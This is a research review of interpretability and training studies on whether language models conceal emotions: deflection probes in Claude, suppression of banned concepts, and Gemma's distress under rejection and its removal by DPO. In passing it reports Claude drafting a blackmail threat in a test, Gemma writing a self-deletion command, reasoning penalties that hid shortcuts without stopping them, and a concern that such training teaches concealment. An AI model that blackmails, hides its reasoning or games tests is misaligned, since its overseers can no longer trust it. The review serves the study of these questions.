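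The deflection vector for hidden anger has very little in common with the ordinary "angry" vector, which it should resemble if deflection vectors represented an inner emotion. It is closer to "docile" and "hurt", emotions that people might show in place of anger. But it is more than a mixture of these. When the team removed everything the deflection vectors shared with the main directions of the ordinary emotion vectors, each kept about 80% of its length (the removed part had about 60%, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). What remained still promoted words for the hidden emotion.

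In ordinary documents, the vector for hidden anger activates when people say "I am not angry" but probably are. The vector for hidden desperation activates when a character brushes off a question with "it's just family stuff". The vectors for hidden positive emotions are harder to interpret, perhaps because people have fewer reasons to hide those emotions.

The team also tried to trigger anger deflection in Claude's own replies. When users described an injustice, such as a neighbor beating his children, Claude openly disapproved and the deflection probe stayed low. When users called Claude useless or stupid, it replied calmly, and the deflection probe rose while the ordinary "angry" probe did not. Calm and neutral remarks had no effect on the deflection probe once the team removed its overlap with ordinary emotions.

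This fits the idea of an emotion that the situation implies but the text leaves out. However, the deflection vectors also responded to some very positive messages, which the team can't explain. The positive prompts were compliments to Claude, such as "You've never let me down". The insults were also about Claude, while the injustices were about other people, so the vectors might partly respond to Claude answering a personal remark politely. Neutral remarks about Claude would test this.

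The "desperate deflection" probe is also hard to interpret as a sign of hidden feeling. During training, it responded when Claude worked through puzzles with constraints, such as finding a word whose letters add up to a given total. Claude tried "block" and "bloom" and noted that one was too low and the other too high. Nothing in this text suggests that Claude is concealing desperation, though repeated near misses might imply desperation in a person.

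Steering shows more clearly how the vectors affect wording. The team wrote scenes in which a man named David feels a strong emotion and a friend offers help, then had the model write David's reply.

| David's situation | No steering | Deflection vector added | Ordinary emotion vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| His grandmother has died | "I just feel so lost without her." | "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." | "I'm really excited about this." |
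| His wife has been unfaithful | Says he is angry enough to kill her | "I'm just so hurt." | "I am very happy." |
| A man he owes money has threatened him | Says he is afraid the man will kill him | "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." | Describes the threat and asks what to do |

Subtracting the ordinary vector made David sound as though he had a different emotion, at least in the first two scenes. Adding the deflection vector usually made him deny or avoid the emotion, but in the anger scene he admitted to being hurt instead, which fits the similarity between the anger deflection and "hurt" vectors. These are a few printed examples rather than scored samples, but they suggest that a model can lose emotional wording in at least two ways, and a calm reply alone doesn't show which has happened.

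In the blackmail test, the anger deflection reading rose as Claude drafted its polite threat, while the "angry" reading stayed low. Steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on the blackmail rate, which is evidence against suppressed rage driving the blackmail. The deflection reading probably has more to do with the email's tone than with the decision to send it. The team's evidence that deflection changes wording comes from scenes like David's, so they would need to score the tone of the steered blackmail runs to establish a dissociation.

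### The white bear study

Psychologists have long known that trying to suppress a thought can make it more prominent. In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues studied this by telling people not to think about a white bear. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, with a partial replication in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They used 17 concepts with eight writing prompts each, and gave every prompt in five versions:

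| Version | Addition to "Describe an arctic environment" |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing |
| Mention | Include a white bear |
| Direct ban | Do not mention a white bear |
| Indirect ban | Do not mention or allude to a large white arctic mammal |
| Unrelated ban | Do not mention flowers |

The concepts described include weapons, self-harm, religion, fraud and passwords, but no emotions. Self-harm is an emotional topic, but avoiding the topic is different from hiding sadness. The results therefore concern forbidden topics and apply to emotions only by analogy.

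Ramnauth and Scassellati trained a probe for each concept at every layer, using text that contained the concept and similar text that did not. The probes' accuracy on held-out text was about 78% to 83%, depending on which tokens were used. The table gives the average probe score in Llama, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the layer where a direct ban had its largest effect.

| Tokens the probe reads | Absent | Direct ban | Mention |
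|---|---|---|---|
| Words for the concept (layer 4) | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All tokens (layer 1) | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Last token (layer 3) | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The first two rows are weak evidence that the model keeps thinking about the bear, because the probes seem to be detecting the words in the instruction. A probe will detect the concept in the words "white bear" whether or not the model uses them for anything. On the words for the concept, the gap between the direct ban and the absent version was already 0.58 at layer 0, before the model had done any processing, and it was 0.59 at the last layer.

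The last token is more informative because it is usually not part of the concept's name. At that token, the effect of the ban peaked at layer 3 and faded in deeper layers. This is also the only row where the ban scored clearly higher than the mention, as the human white bear effect would predict. Word order may explain the difference, because the sample ban ends with "white bear" while the sample request to include one ends with "in the description", so the last token directly follows the concept only in the ban. Overall, Ramnauth and Scassellati found that concepts were easiest to recover after a mention, and they don't claim to have reproduced the stronger human effect.

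The indirect ban is the study's best control for vocabulary because it never names the concept. In Llama, the probe score averaged 0.14 when the concept was absent, 0.55 under an indirect ban and 0.77 after a mention, and the order was the same in the other two models. The effect therefore doesn't require the word itself. But the indirect ban still puts the concept into the model's input by describing it, for example by referring to a polar bear as a large white arctic mammal.

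### Traces of the banned topic in the text

To test whether a banned concept still affected the writing, Ramnauth and Scassellati measured how close each output was in meaning to the concept. Similarity averaged 0.285 under a direct ban, slightly above the 0.273 for matching prompts with no ban. Both were far below the average of about 0.40 for outputs that had to include the concept. For instance, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about safety planning and psychiatric care.

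Telling the model not to mention something unrelated produced text with a similarity of 0.297 to the original concept, higher than when the model was told not to mention that concept. So the small increase in similarity from banning the concept, compared with no ban, could come from adding any prohibition to the prompt.

Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that broke a ban, which complicates both comparisons. The exclusion removes the outputs closest to the concept from the banned conditions but not from the others. It also guarantees the reported rate of zero forbidden words under a ban. Their similarity results cover 375 outputs under the direct ban and 408 without one. If the missing 33 broke the ban, the model mentioned the concept about 8% of the time when told not to, compared with 10% when the prompt didn't mention it.

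Their attention results have a similar weakness. On average, across only seven matched pairs, a direct ban drew no more attention to the concept's words than an unrelated ban did. A few individual attention heads showed a larger difference, with p-values of about 0.004 to 0.016, but Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so around 16 would reach 0.016 by chance.

### Remembering a rule

To follow the instruction "do not mention anger", a model has to represent anger well enough to recognize and avoid it, so a representation of anger in its activations may be part of how it complies. Ramnauth and Scassellati offer this explanation for their results, and note that their experiments can't show whether the representation helps the model comply or merely accompanies compliance. The same explanation covers much of what the hidden-emotion probes found, because a model writing Cameron's calm replies, like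 a novelist, has to keep track of Cameron's desperation.

Reading a negated word also has a brief effect. Sofroniew and colleagues found that when a user tells Claude that they are *not* feeling an emotion, the matching probe rises on the emotion word in the early layers, much as it does when the user says they are feeling it, but drops to nearly zero by the late layers. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found that telling a model not to mention something makes it more accessible to the model immediately afterwards, and that this rebound grows when the text that follows is longer or related in meaning.

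The forbidden concept need not stay active while the model writes about something else. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were told to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. When the instruction was not to think about the word, its measured activation on the copied text fell to about its normal level in most models, with a weak trace in some. Both instructions contain the word, so its presence in the prompt isn't enough to keep that activation high. It is therefore important to measure activations on the model's own output and not on the instruction.

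### The default professional tone

Assistants often sound composed without any instruction to hide an emotion. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) gave Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B emotional messages in the style of Reddit posts, under three system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). One was empty, another read "You are very emotional", and the third read "You always remain calm and composed." A larger model labeled the emotion in each reply. The table shows how often Qwen's reply matched the emotion in the user's message.

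| User's emotion | Empty prompt | "Very emotional" | "Calm and composed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 18% | 9% | 6% |
| Disgust | 14% | 7% | 3% |
| Fear | 40% | 48% | 32% |
| Sadness | 56% | 95% | 51% |
| Joy | 81% | 76% | 73% |
| Neutral | 83% | 21% | 84% |

Zhang and Zhong conclude that the models adopt a professional tone by default, which suppresses negative emotions. The calm prompt changed fairly little, as expected if the models already sound calm by default. Qwen probably detects anger even though it doesn't respond angrily, since a probe on its last layer identified the emotion of 79% of messages.

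"Suppresses" may be the wrong word, however. A helpful person doesn't usually answer an angry customer with anger, and may not be holding any back. If Qwen had been suppressing anger, telling it to be very emotional should have made its angry replies to angry users more common, but they became half as common. In Llama they rose only from 16% to 20%. Both models instead gave sad replies far more often, and only about 15% of those went to users whose messages were sad.

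Some of the labels are also unreliable, because a language model assigned them. In the example that Zhang and Zhong print, a user writes "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" and the label is sadness.

Zhang and Zhong describe the models' internal emotional states as malleable, but in this experiment they scored only the text of the replies. In a separate test they did read activations, and a probe could identify the user's original emotion hundreds of tokens into the reply. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. This is evidence that the model keeps information about the user, which it needs for a suitable answer. The probe could also be detecting the emotion from the reply's content, since advice about a threat differs from congratulations.

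Steering gives better evidence that the assistant's role limits what it expresses about itself. Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors at high strength while Claude completed sentences beginning "He feels" and "I feel". With "angry" added, Claude described a man with clenched fists and bared teeth, but wrote that it was itself "functioning properly right now - systems running, ready to help". Steering raised the probability of the matching emotion word in both cases, so the vector still affected Claude's predictions even when the sampled sentence sounded almost mechanical. The paper prints only one completion per condition, but a trained professional tone would produce this kind of mismatch.

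### Whether hiding an emotion affects later choices

Only Sofroniew and colleagues measured a later choice, when they steered Claude with deflection vectors in the blackmail test, but they didn't tell Claude to hide an emotion. Ramnauth and Scassellati scored the content of the text and Zhang and Zhong scored its tone, but neither study gave the model a decision to make afterwards. These studies therefore can't show whether an emotion that a model leaves out of its text still influences what it does.

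Researchers could test this by varying the situation and the instruction separately. In a bargaining game, for example, the other player could treat the model fairly or cheat it, and the prompt could include no instruction about tone or tell the model not to express anger.

| | No instruction | "Do not express anger" |
|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment | Baseline | Effect of the rule alone |
| Cheating | Effect of the situation alone | Rule and situation together |

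If the anger reading under the ban were the same whether or not the other player had cheated, it would reflect only the rule. If cheating raised the reading despite the ban, it would reflect something besides the rule, though that could still be a record of what the other player did. The model would then accept or reject an unfair offer by answering with a single letter. Subtracting the "angry" vector before that choice would test whether the vector influenced it. A further version could use the instruction "remain calm and composed", which calls for the same restraint without putting the word "anger" in the prompt.

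## Training Gemma to stop expressing distress

Developers can train a model not to express an emotion instead of telling it not to. Soligo and colleagues did this with Google's Gemma 3 27B, which often writes despairing text when a user keeps rejecting its answers but almost never did so after a short round of training. They then checked the activations for a distressed state behind the calmer text. The emotion readings had fallen too, so on their measures they found no dissociation between expression and internal state. But the readings are based on how much the model leans toward emotional words, so they could miss a state that affects behavior in other ways. The team also didn't measure any choices that such a state might influence.

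### Unsolvable puzzles and repeated rejection

In every test, the user sets a task and then rejects every answer the model gives. Each conversation lasts three to eight turns. Most of the tasks are number puzzles with no solution. In one, the model starts with $16 and has to reach exactly $57 by adding $11, adding $15 and doubling, each exactly once. The six possible orders give only $58, $69, $73 or $84. Other conversations start with an easy question, such as the capital of France, or with a message from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Some rejections are insulting or sarcastic, but most are neutral, such as "No, that's not right. Try again."

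Soligo and colleagues collected 4,000 responses from each model and had the judge model rate the frustration in each one from 0 to 10. A mild apology scores 1 or 2, and a complete breakdown scores 9 or 10. They count a score of 5 or more as high frustration. When a second model rescored a sample, 78% of its ratings were within one point of the first judge's. The judge still makes strange mistakes, such as giving a 5 to a reply about font settings from the open model OLMo, apparently because it contained the phrase "unbearable text mode".

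Gemma 27B scored 5 or more in over 70% of the eight-turn runs, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. That gap is too large for a few misread phrases to explain. Gemma 27B's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

Gemma's expressed distress depends more on the user rejecting its answer than on its failure to solve the puzzle. When the user replied "Okay" or "Continue" instead, the average distress score on the impossible puzzles stayed at about 1.7, although Gemma still hadn't solved them. This result is equally consistent with Gemma imitating how people write to a harsh critic and with criticism triggering an internal state.

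Google's post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to have made Gemma more likely to express distress. Soligo and colleagues gave several models the first 20 tokens of a reply, before any emotional wording, and had them continue it. The assistant version of Gemma introduced high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for the version without post-training. The assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo introduced it in none.

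### Three attempts to calm Gemma

The team tried reassuring prompts and two kinds of fine-tuning.

| Method | What Gemma received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Messages such as "Stay positive" with each request | Average score fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 650 calm responses to copy, plus 500 ordinary ones | No reduction, and a slight increase in one version |
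| Preference training | 280 pairs of a calm and a frustrated response | High-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3% |

The prompting figures come from three-turn puzzle conversations, while the 35% and 0.3% are averages across all test types. Even with constant reassurance, Gemma expressed high frustration more often than any model outside the Gemma and Gemini families did without reassurance.

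Supervised fine-tuning may have failed partly because it made Gemma wordier. On puzzles with emotional rejections, its average response grew from 447 words to 836 with one set of calm examples and 1,074 with another. Since the judge scores only the most negative quotation, a longer response has more chances to score high.

The preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model a preferred and a rejected response to the same conversation. For each pair, it reduces the loss

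loss = −log σ(β[Δ_calm − Δ_frustrated]),

where Δ is how much a response's log-probability has changed since training began, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls when the calm response gains on the frustrated one. DPO can therefore push down frustrated responses directly, while supervised fine-tuning only pushes up calm ones. DPO left the length of Gemma's responses almost unchanged, so the drop in distress doesn't come from Gemma writing less.

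The training pairs were less extreme than the result suggests. Two-thirds of the rejected responses scored only 3, and 12% scored 5 or more. The calm responses also contained some emotion. One that the judge scored 0 included "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase", an explicit emotional statement that the judge should have counted. The training taught Gemma to favor ordinary apology over self-reproach, but not to avoid feeling words altogether.

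All 280 pairs came from number puzzles, but distress also decreased on factual questions, on WildChat messages, and in open conversations where another model tried to provoke anger, fear, depression or frustration. Scores on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall, which rules out the worry that Gemma had become calm by giving up on hard problems. But nobody rejects the model's answers in those tests, so they don't measure how it performs under the conditions that used to distress it.

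The training also didn't remove Gemma's ability to spiral. The team took responses that had scored 7 or more, cut off the last 200 tokens, paraphrased the rest and had the trained model continue. The continuation scored 5 or more in 38% of cases, about as often as with Gemma without post-training. DPO seems to have kept Gemma from starting to spiral but not taught it to stop once it had started.

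### Reading emotion in the middle layers

Gemma's text could become calmer without its internal state changing, so Soligo and colleagues ran two checks on the model's internals. In the first, they repeated the DPO training but updated only some of Gemma's 62 layers.

| Layers that training could change | Effect on expressed distress |
|---|---|
| Last 20 | Too small |
| Last 30 | Close to training every layer |
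| 25–30 only, or 30–35 only | Close to training every layer |
| 20–25 only, or 35–40 only | Slightly weaker |
| 40–50 only | Minimal |

They reason that if DPO changed only the wording, changing the last layers should have been enough, because those layers are closest to the choice of words. Since the training had to reach the middle of the network, it probably changed something that comes before the wording.

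The second check measured emotion in the activations. At a middle layer, the researchers converted the residual stream into scores for every token, as if that layer were the last one. They had sorted Gemma's vocabulary into words for anger, surprise, disgust, joy, fear and sadness, about 1,200 tokens in all. The reading for an emotion *e* is

reading_e = average over the tokens *t* for *e* of (score_t − mean_t) / sd_t,

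where the mean and standard deviation (sd) for each token come from 500 WildChat samples. A reading of 1 means that the layer favors words for that emotion by one standard deviation more than usual. Because the scores for all tokens tend to rise and fall together during a conversation, the team also subtracted the part that random tokens shared.

They ran the same frustrated conversations through Gemma before and after DPO. Because both models processed identical text, the trained model's calmer writing couldn't lower its readings. In one conversation of 12,000 tokens, the original model's anger reading averaged 0.6 by the end of the first turn, and its sadness reading became the higher of the two toward the end, as the reply broke down into sad faces. In the trained model, neither reading rose above 0.2.

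Across 12 conversations, the original model's readings for every emotion except joy were already high 20 to 40 tokens before its first emotional words, so the readings don't just follow emotional wording. They peaked at about 1.5, compared with 0.5 after DPO, so the training reduced them along with the wording.

### Whether a state could have survived

The main weakness of the readings is that they measure how strongly a middle layer favors emotional words. DPO trained Gemma to make such words less likely, so lower readings are partly a direct result of that training. The readings also would not detect a state that made Gemma more likely to cheat or give up but did not favor emotional words.

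The choice of emotions adds to the problem, because the six categories don't include desperation, the emotion that increased cheating in Claude. Words for desperation may have been counted under fear or sadness, or under neither.

A reading based on vocabulary can also miss emotion in early layers. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions in Gemma 2, an older version of the model, and checked at which layer each vector began to favor its own emotion word. In the 27B model, the typical word ranked outside the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens until layer 23 of 46, where it entered in a single step. Some of the structure of the emotion vectors was present much earlier. If Gemma 3 is similar, a reading based on vocabulary would barely detect an emotion in the first half of its layers.

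This also weakens the argument from the layer experiments. Layer 31 is halfway through Gemma 3 and in the middle of the range where DPO worked best. The training might have reduced a distressed state there or weakened the step that connects the state to words. Either change would require access to the middle layers and would lower the readings.

Hollowell also provides some evidence against relocation, the possibility that training moved the state to a direction the old measure doesn't cover. Ordinary post-training left the arrangement of Gemma 2's emotion vectors largely unchanged, so training doesn't usually rearrange how a model represents emotion. DPO against distress might have a different effect, since it targets emotional output. Researchers could test for relocation directly by computing new emotion vectors from the trained Gemma's own activations, including one for desperation, and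 comparing their readings on the same conversations.

Soligo and colleagues doubt that Gemma could hide an internal state, because a model whose output breaks down into rows of emojis doesn't seem able to control what it expresses. This is reasonable evidence against deliberate masking, but training could also hide a state without any strategy on the model's part, by weakening the link between that state and the model's wording.

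As a control to help with both checks, the team could also train Gemma on 280 pairs that differ in something unrelated to emotion, such as formatting, and read its activations again. If the emotion readings fell after that training too, the drop would not be specific to distress.

### Adding a choice to the test

In *Gemma Gets Help*, Shah extended the rejections to 20 turns and told Gemma in the system prompt that it could run a command to delete itself if it became too frustrated. By the last turn, the standard version of Gemma 3 27B had written the command in 49% of runs with math puzzles and 36% of runs with WildChat messages. It almost never did so when the user accepted its answers.

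Shah then trained the model on 1,868 examples that kept the frustrating conversation but replaced the frustrated reply with a calm one, usually the model's own answer when asked the same question without any rejections. Self-deletion fell to 0% on the math puzzles and 1.6% on WildChat, and no last-turn response scored 5 or more. Expression and behavior fell together, as the internal-state account predicts if the training removed the state. Supervised fine-tuning on calm replies can therefore work, although it failed for Soligo and colleagues.

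However, the choice wasn't independent of the wording, because the prompt offered the command as a response to frustration, and writing it was close to saying "I am too frustrated". The calm replies in the training data also gave Gemma hundreds of examples of continuing after rejection. Shah didn't read the activations, and the study didn't use the DPO-trained model. A better measure would be a choice that nobody describes in emotional terms, such as whether Gemma hardcodes the answers to an impossible coding test.

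Another of Shah's results looks like a dissociation but may be a selection effect. Encouraging rejections, such as "You're getting closer!", cut self-deletion on the math puzzles to about a quarter, but among runs that reached turn 20, average frustration was higher than with neutral rejections. Shah suggests that encouragement holds frustration back until it bursts out. A simpler explanation is that, with neutral rejections, the runs with the most frustration probably end early in self-deletion and drop out of the average, while encouragement keeps more of them going.

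A small experiment on Gemma 2 9B points the other way. In *gemma-2-9b-it DGS Phase-4 DPO adapter*, the developer ebt005 used DPO to reduce distressed wording and measured other effects of a hostile message that falsely tells the model its answer was wrong. One of these was the change in the answer margin, which is roughly how strongly the model favors one answer over the others. Training cut distressed wording by 65.8%, but the hostile message changed the margin as much as before, which on its face is a single dissociation.

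This is weak evidence, because the plan required training to cut distress by at least 80% and it fell short, so the remaining distress might explain the remaining effect. The control is more useful. ebt005 trained a second model only to prefer shorter responses, and its distressed wording fell by 34.2%. Without that comparison, about half of the first model's reduction could have been mistaken for a specific effect of training against distress.

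### The warning about concealment

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave its negative emotion representations in place and teach it to conceal them, a habit that could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. They add that if the training removed those representations completely, the model might fail to respond properly to a really alarming situation.

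This is a prediction, not an experimental result, and the Gemma readings are evidence against it for one model and one kind of training. The closest support comes from Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning, which reduced mentions of shortcuts without reducing the shortcuts. The penalty applied to reasoning that the model could leave out while still taking the shortcut. Gemma's puzzle conversations involved no separate action that could continue after the expressions of distress stopped, so they offered little opportunity to detect concealment.

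Post-training shifted Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion readings toward gloomier emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues print replies from before and after post-training, and these mostly changed in the same direction. When a user called Claude basically perfect, the "happy" reading was lower after post-training, and the "vulnerable" and "uneasy" readings were higher. The earlier version replied that it was flattered, while the final version said such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". When asked about being replaced by a newer model, the earlier version said it would accept the decision, while the final version found something "unsettling" in it.

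In these examples, training changed the internal readings and the wording together, the opposite of what concealment would produce. Some agreement is likely whatever the training did, because the readings are taken just before the reply and closely predict its tone. The shift was also larger in later layers, as one would expect if much of it reflected the planned tone. The comparison assumes that each emotion vector means the same thing before and after training, so, like the Gemma readings, it would miss a state that training had moved elsewhere in the model.

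Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models that almost never scored 5 or more for distress under repeated rejection. Its gloomier readings do not establish that it had a hidden state, because they come from different conversations than the distress scores. Also, "brooding" and "gloomy" describe quiet moods, which a judge looking for outbursts would score low even if the model expressed them openly.

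### How easily distress comes back

Another way to look for a hidden tendency is to measure how little training brings it out. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models on 450 examples of distressed replies to puzzles, while allowing only a random fraction of the trainable parameters to change. They expected a model that already has the tendency to need fewer parameters than one that has to learn it. Their measure divides the distress score after limited training by the score after training all the parameters:

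recovered elicitability = (score with a fraction *p* of parameters) / (score with all parameters).

Gemma needed 15% to 25% of the parameters to match the distress it showed after full training. Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B did not match theirs even with 25%. In a second comparison, the team trained Gemma to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. With 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.89 for distress and zero for both other behaviors.

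The 0.89 makes the method look somewhat better than it is. On a scale from 0 to 100, Gemma scored 15 for distress before any training, 35 after training 5% of the parameters, and 39 after full training. Subtracting the starting score gives (35 − 15) / (39 − 15), or about 0.83. During full training, the score had also peaked at 61 before falling to 39, and using that peak instead gives a ratio of only about 0.43. Gemma's scores for Greek and birds stayed below 1, so the contrast with distress remains.

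Kane and colleagues tested the standard Gemma 3 27B, not the version trained with DPO to express less distress. The standard model was already known to become distressed over several turns, and their result confirms that limited training can bring out this tendency in response to single questions. It provides no evidence about whether DPO removed the tendency.

Researchers could test this by applying the same method to the DPO-trained model. If that model relearned distress as easily as the standard one, DPO would have hidden the tendency without removing it. If it needed as many parameters as Qwen or OLMo, DPO would have weakened the tendency itself. This test would only measure how readily Gemma writes distressed text, so researchers would still need to measure its choices under rejection to find out whether a state that affects behavior remained.

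## Emotional tone that leaves accuracy and decisions unchanged

In several of the experiments so far, a model's behavior changed while its tone stayed level. The reverse, a change in tone without a change in behavior, would complete a double dissociation, but there is less evidence for it than the number of studies on emotional prompts suggests. Most of those studies add emotion to the prompt and score the answers for accuracy, without checking whether the answers became more emotional. Studies that steer a model's tone and have people rate the result focus on tone and readability instead of accuracy. Research on training models to sound warm measures both tone and accuracy. Early work found that warmth raised error rates by about 7 percentage points, but a later comparison with a better control found almost no average loss of accuracy on three of the same tests. None of these studies gave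 the model a choice such as whether to cheat, so they don't show whether a change in tone affects decisions.

### Emotional prompts and benchmark scores

An emotional prompt does not necessarily change the tone of a model's reply. In Zhang and Zhong's experiment, Qwen3-4B gave angry replies to only 18% of angry messages. Unchanged accuracy under an angry prompt is therefore a dissociation between expression and behavior only if the model's answers became angrier.

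In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced EmotionPrompt, a well-known early method that adds emotional sentences to a prompt to improve the model's results, and reported gains across benchmarks. Later results are much less encouraging. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before each question, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" They tested six emotions on six benchmarks covering school mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense, social situations and a mixed set of hard reasoning problems. The main models were Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

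Accuracy usually changed very little. The results for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, also include a fourth model:

| Model | No emotion | Emotional sentence first | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.0% | 94.6–95.4% | 88.4–93.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | 92.9–94.9% | 87.0–92.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 94.6–95.1% | 87.2–93.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.9% | 93.7–94.2% | 86.7–92.7% |

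Each range covers the six emotions. Paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy more than adding an emotional sentence did, and the "surprise" paraphrases lowered it most, by 7 to 8 points in every model. Zhao and colleagues report no unemotional paraphrases for comparison, so emotion may not be the cause. A careless paraphrase can also change a detail of the problem and make the listed answer wrong.

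The effects varied most on SocialIQA, a benchmark of questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. Emotional context is more relevant there than in arithmetic, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt, and the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's.

On medical questions, accuracy changed only slightly when the wording strengthened from "I am afraid" to "I am very afraid" or "I am extremely afraid". Sentences written by people and by GPT-4o gave similar results, but this comparison used only 219 questions and one model, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

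An average change near zero can hide gains on some questions and losses on others. To look for these, the team trained a small network to choose the most helpful emotion for each question. On new questions, its choices gave more reliable gains than using one fixed emotion. This suggests that some of the changes on individual questions are predictable, but not that emotion causes them, because the baseline had no opening sentence and an unemotional one might also help on some questions.

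In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini messages that expressed joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity, and measured how positive its answers were as well as how accurate. Encouraging messages written by people produced the largest change on factual questions, raising accuracy from 91% to 93%. Anger lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points. Accuracy without emotional text ranged from 89% to 93% across the different comparisons, which is more than it changed with any of the emotional messages.

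To measure sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, the team asked for feedback on arguments, math solutions and poems. GPT-4o mini judged whether the feedback was more positive with or without the emotional message. The messages clearly affected how positive the feedback was. Scores ranged from 0.22 for some insecure messages to 0.73 for some encouraging ones, with 0.5 meaning no difference.

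Patel and colleagues conclude that positive emotions increase sycophancy, but their result depends on who wrote the messages. Encouraging messages written by the model scored above 0.6 on all three kinds of work, while those written by people scored 0.53, 0.48 and 0.39. More positive feedback also isn't always sycophantic, since the model may have changed its tone but kept the same criticisms.

These results seem to show that tone changed but accuracy did not, but tone and accuracy were measured on different tasks. A request for feedback leaves more room for praise than a question about the elements in baking soda. A stronger test would score both tone and correctness in the same answers. The same model also wrote most of the messages, answered them and judged the answers, and the team ran no significance tests.

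### When the tone of a prompt changes the answer

Other studies have found larger effects from the tone of a prompt, but the prompts differed in more than tone. Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, put 52 questions to GPT-4 in positive, neutral and negative versions. One of the neutral questions was "Does coffee improve concentration?" The positive version described the benefit as obvious, and the negative version described it as dubious.

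GPT-4 rated half of its answers to positive prompts as positive, compared with 15% for neutral prompts and 35% for negative ones. However, it was rating whether each answer took an affirmative, negative or neutral position, which concerns agreement more than emotion. The positive and negative prompts also included the user's beliefs. The study is therefore better evidence that leading questions change answers than that emotional tone changes them.

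Bardol also concludes that tone has almost no effect on answers about sensitive topics such as justice and drugs, but the study's table contradicts this. On those topics, GPT-4 gave negative answers to 67% of negative prompts and positive answers to none. It gave positive answers to 40% of positive prompts and negative answers to none. These figures are uncertain because GPT-4 answered each prompt only once, but they don't support the claim that its answers stayed the same.

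A prompt's tone can change the length of an answer much more than its accuracy. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) asked models 570 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, using seven tones that ranged from flattery to threats. The models had to write out their reasoning before choosing an answer.

| Model | Accuracy across tones | Average output in tokens |
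|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8–89.0% | 223–291 |
| GPT-5-nano | 86.2–87.0% | 1,199–1,379 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7–90.1% | 725–942 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85.3–88.3% | 1,222–2,195 |

Response length doesn't measure emotional tone, and the prompts also gave the models reasons unrelated to tone to write more or less. The rude prompt said not to "give any extra text", while the polite one asked the model to read the question carefully. Testing a polite request for brevity and a rude request for care would help separate the effect of tone from that of the instruction.

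Kumar and Dobariya report significant differences in accuracy for three of the models. They tested these by running the same 570 questions ten times, which shows that the differences are repeatable on those questions but not that they would hold for new ones. Each tone also had only one wording, so the differences may not hold for other rude and polite prompts.

### Steering tone and having people rate it

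Steering makes the output itself more emotional, which is closer to the intervention a double dissociation requires. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), 190 people rated text from a version of Llama 3 8B at eight steering strengths, scoring each emotion from 0 to 7.

| Target emotion | Rating with no steering | Rating at the highest strength |
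|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

People noticed the change for every emotion except surprise. The text stayed about as easy to understand up to a strength of roughly 0.15 and became harder to follow above that. A drop in accuracy at the highest strength, 0.35, could therefore come from disrupting the model rather than from the added emotion.

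Diallo and colleagues did not test accuracy. Their 19 prompts asked for responses that have no correct answer, such as a comment on a customer's review of a business. Their ratings can't show whether the facts stayed the same, although the paper describes style as a filter that changes the phrasing and leaves the facts alone.

The human ratings also show that automatic scoring can understate changes in emotion. In text that people found much angrier, a common emotion classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A study that relied on this classifier could have reported that steering toward anger had little effect on expression.

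Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, steered three models toward eight emotions. A judge model's average ratings of emotional intensity rose from about 70 to 84. The team also used human evaluators and reports that the steered text largely kept its meaning and fluency. The test scenarios were social situations chosen to allow both neutral and emotional replies, so these results do not show that steering leaves factual accuracy unchanged.

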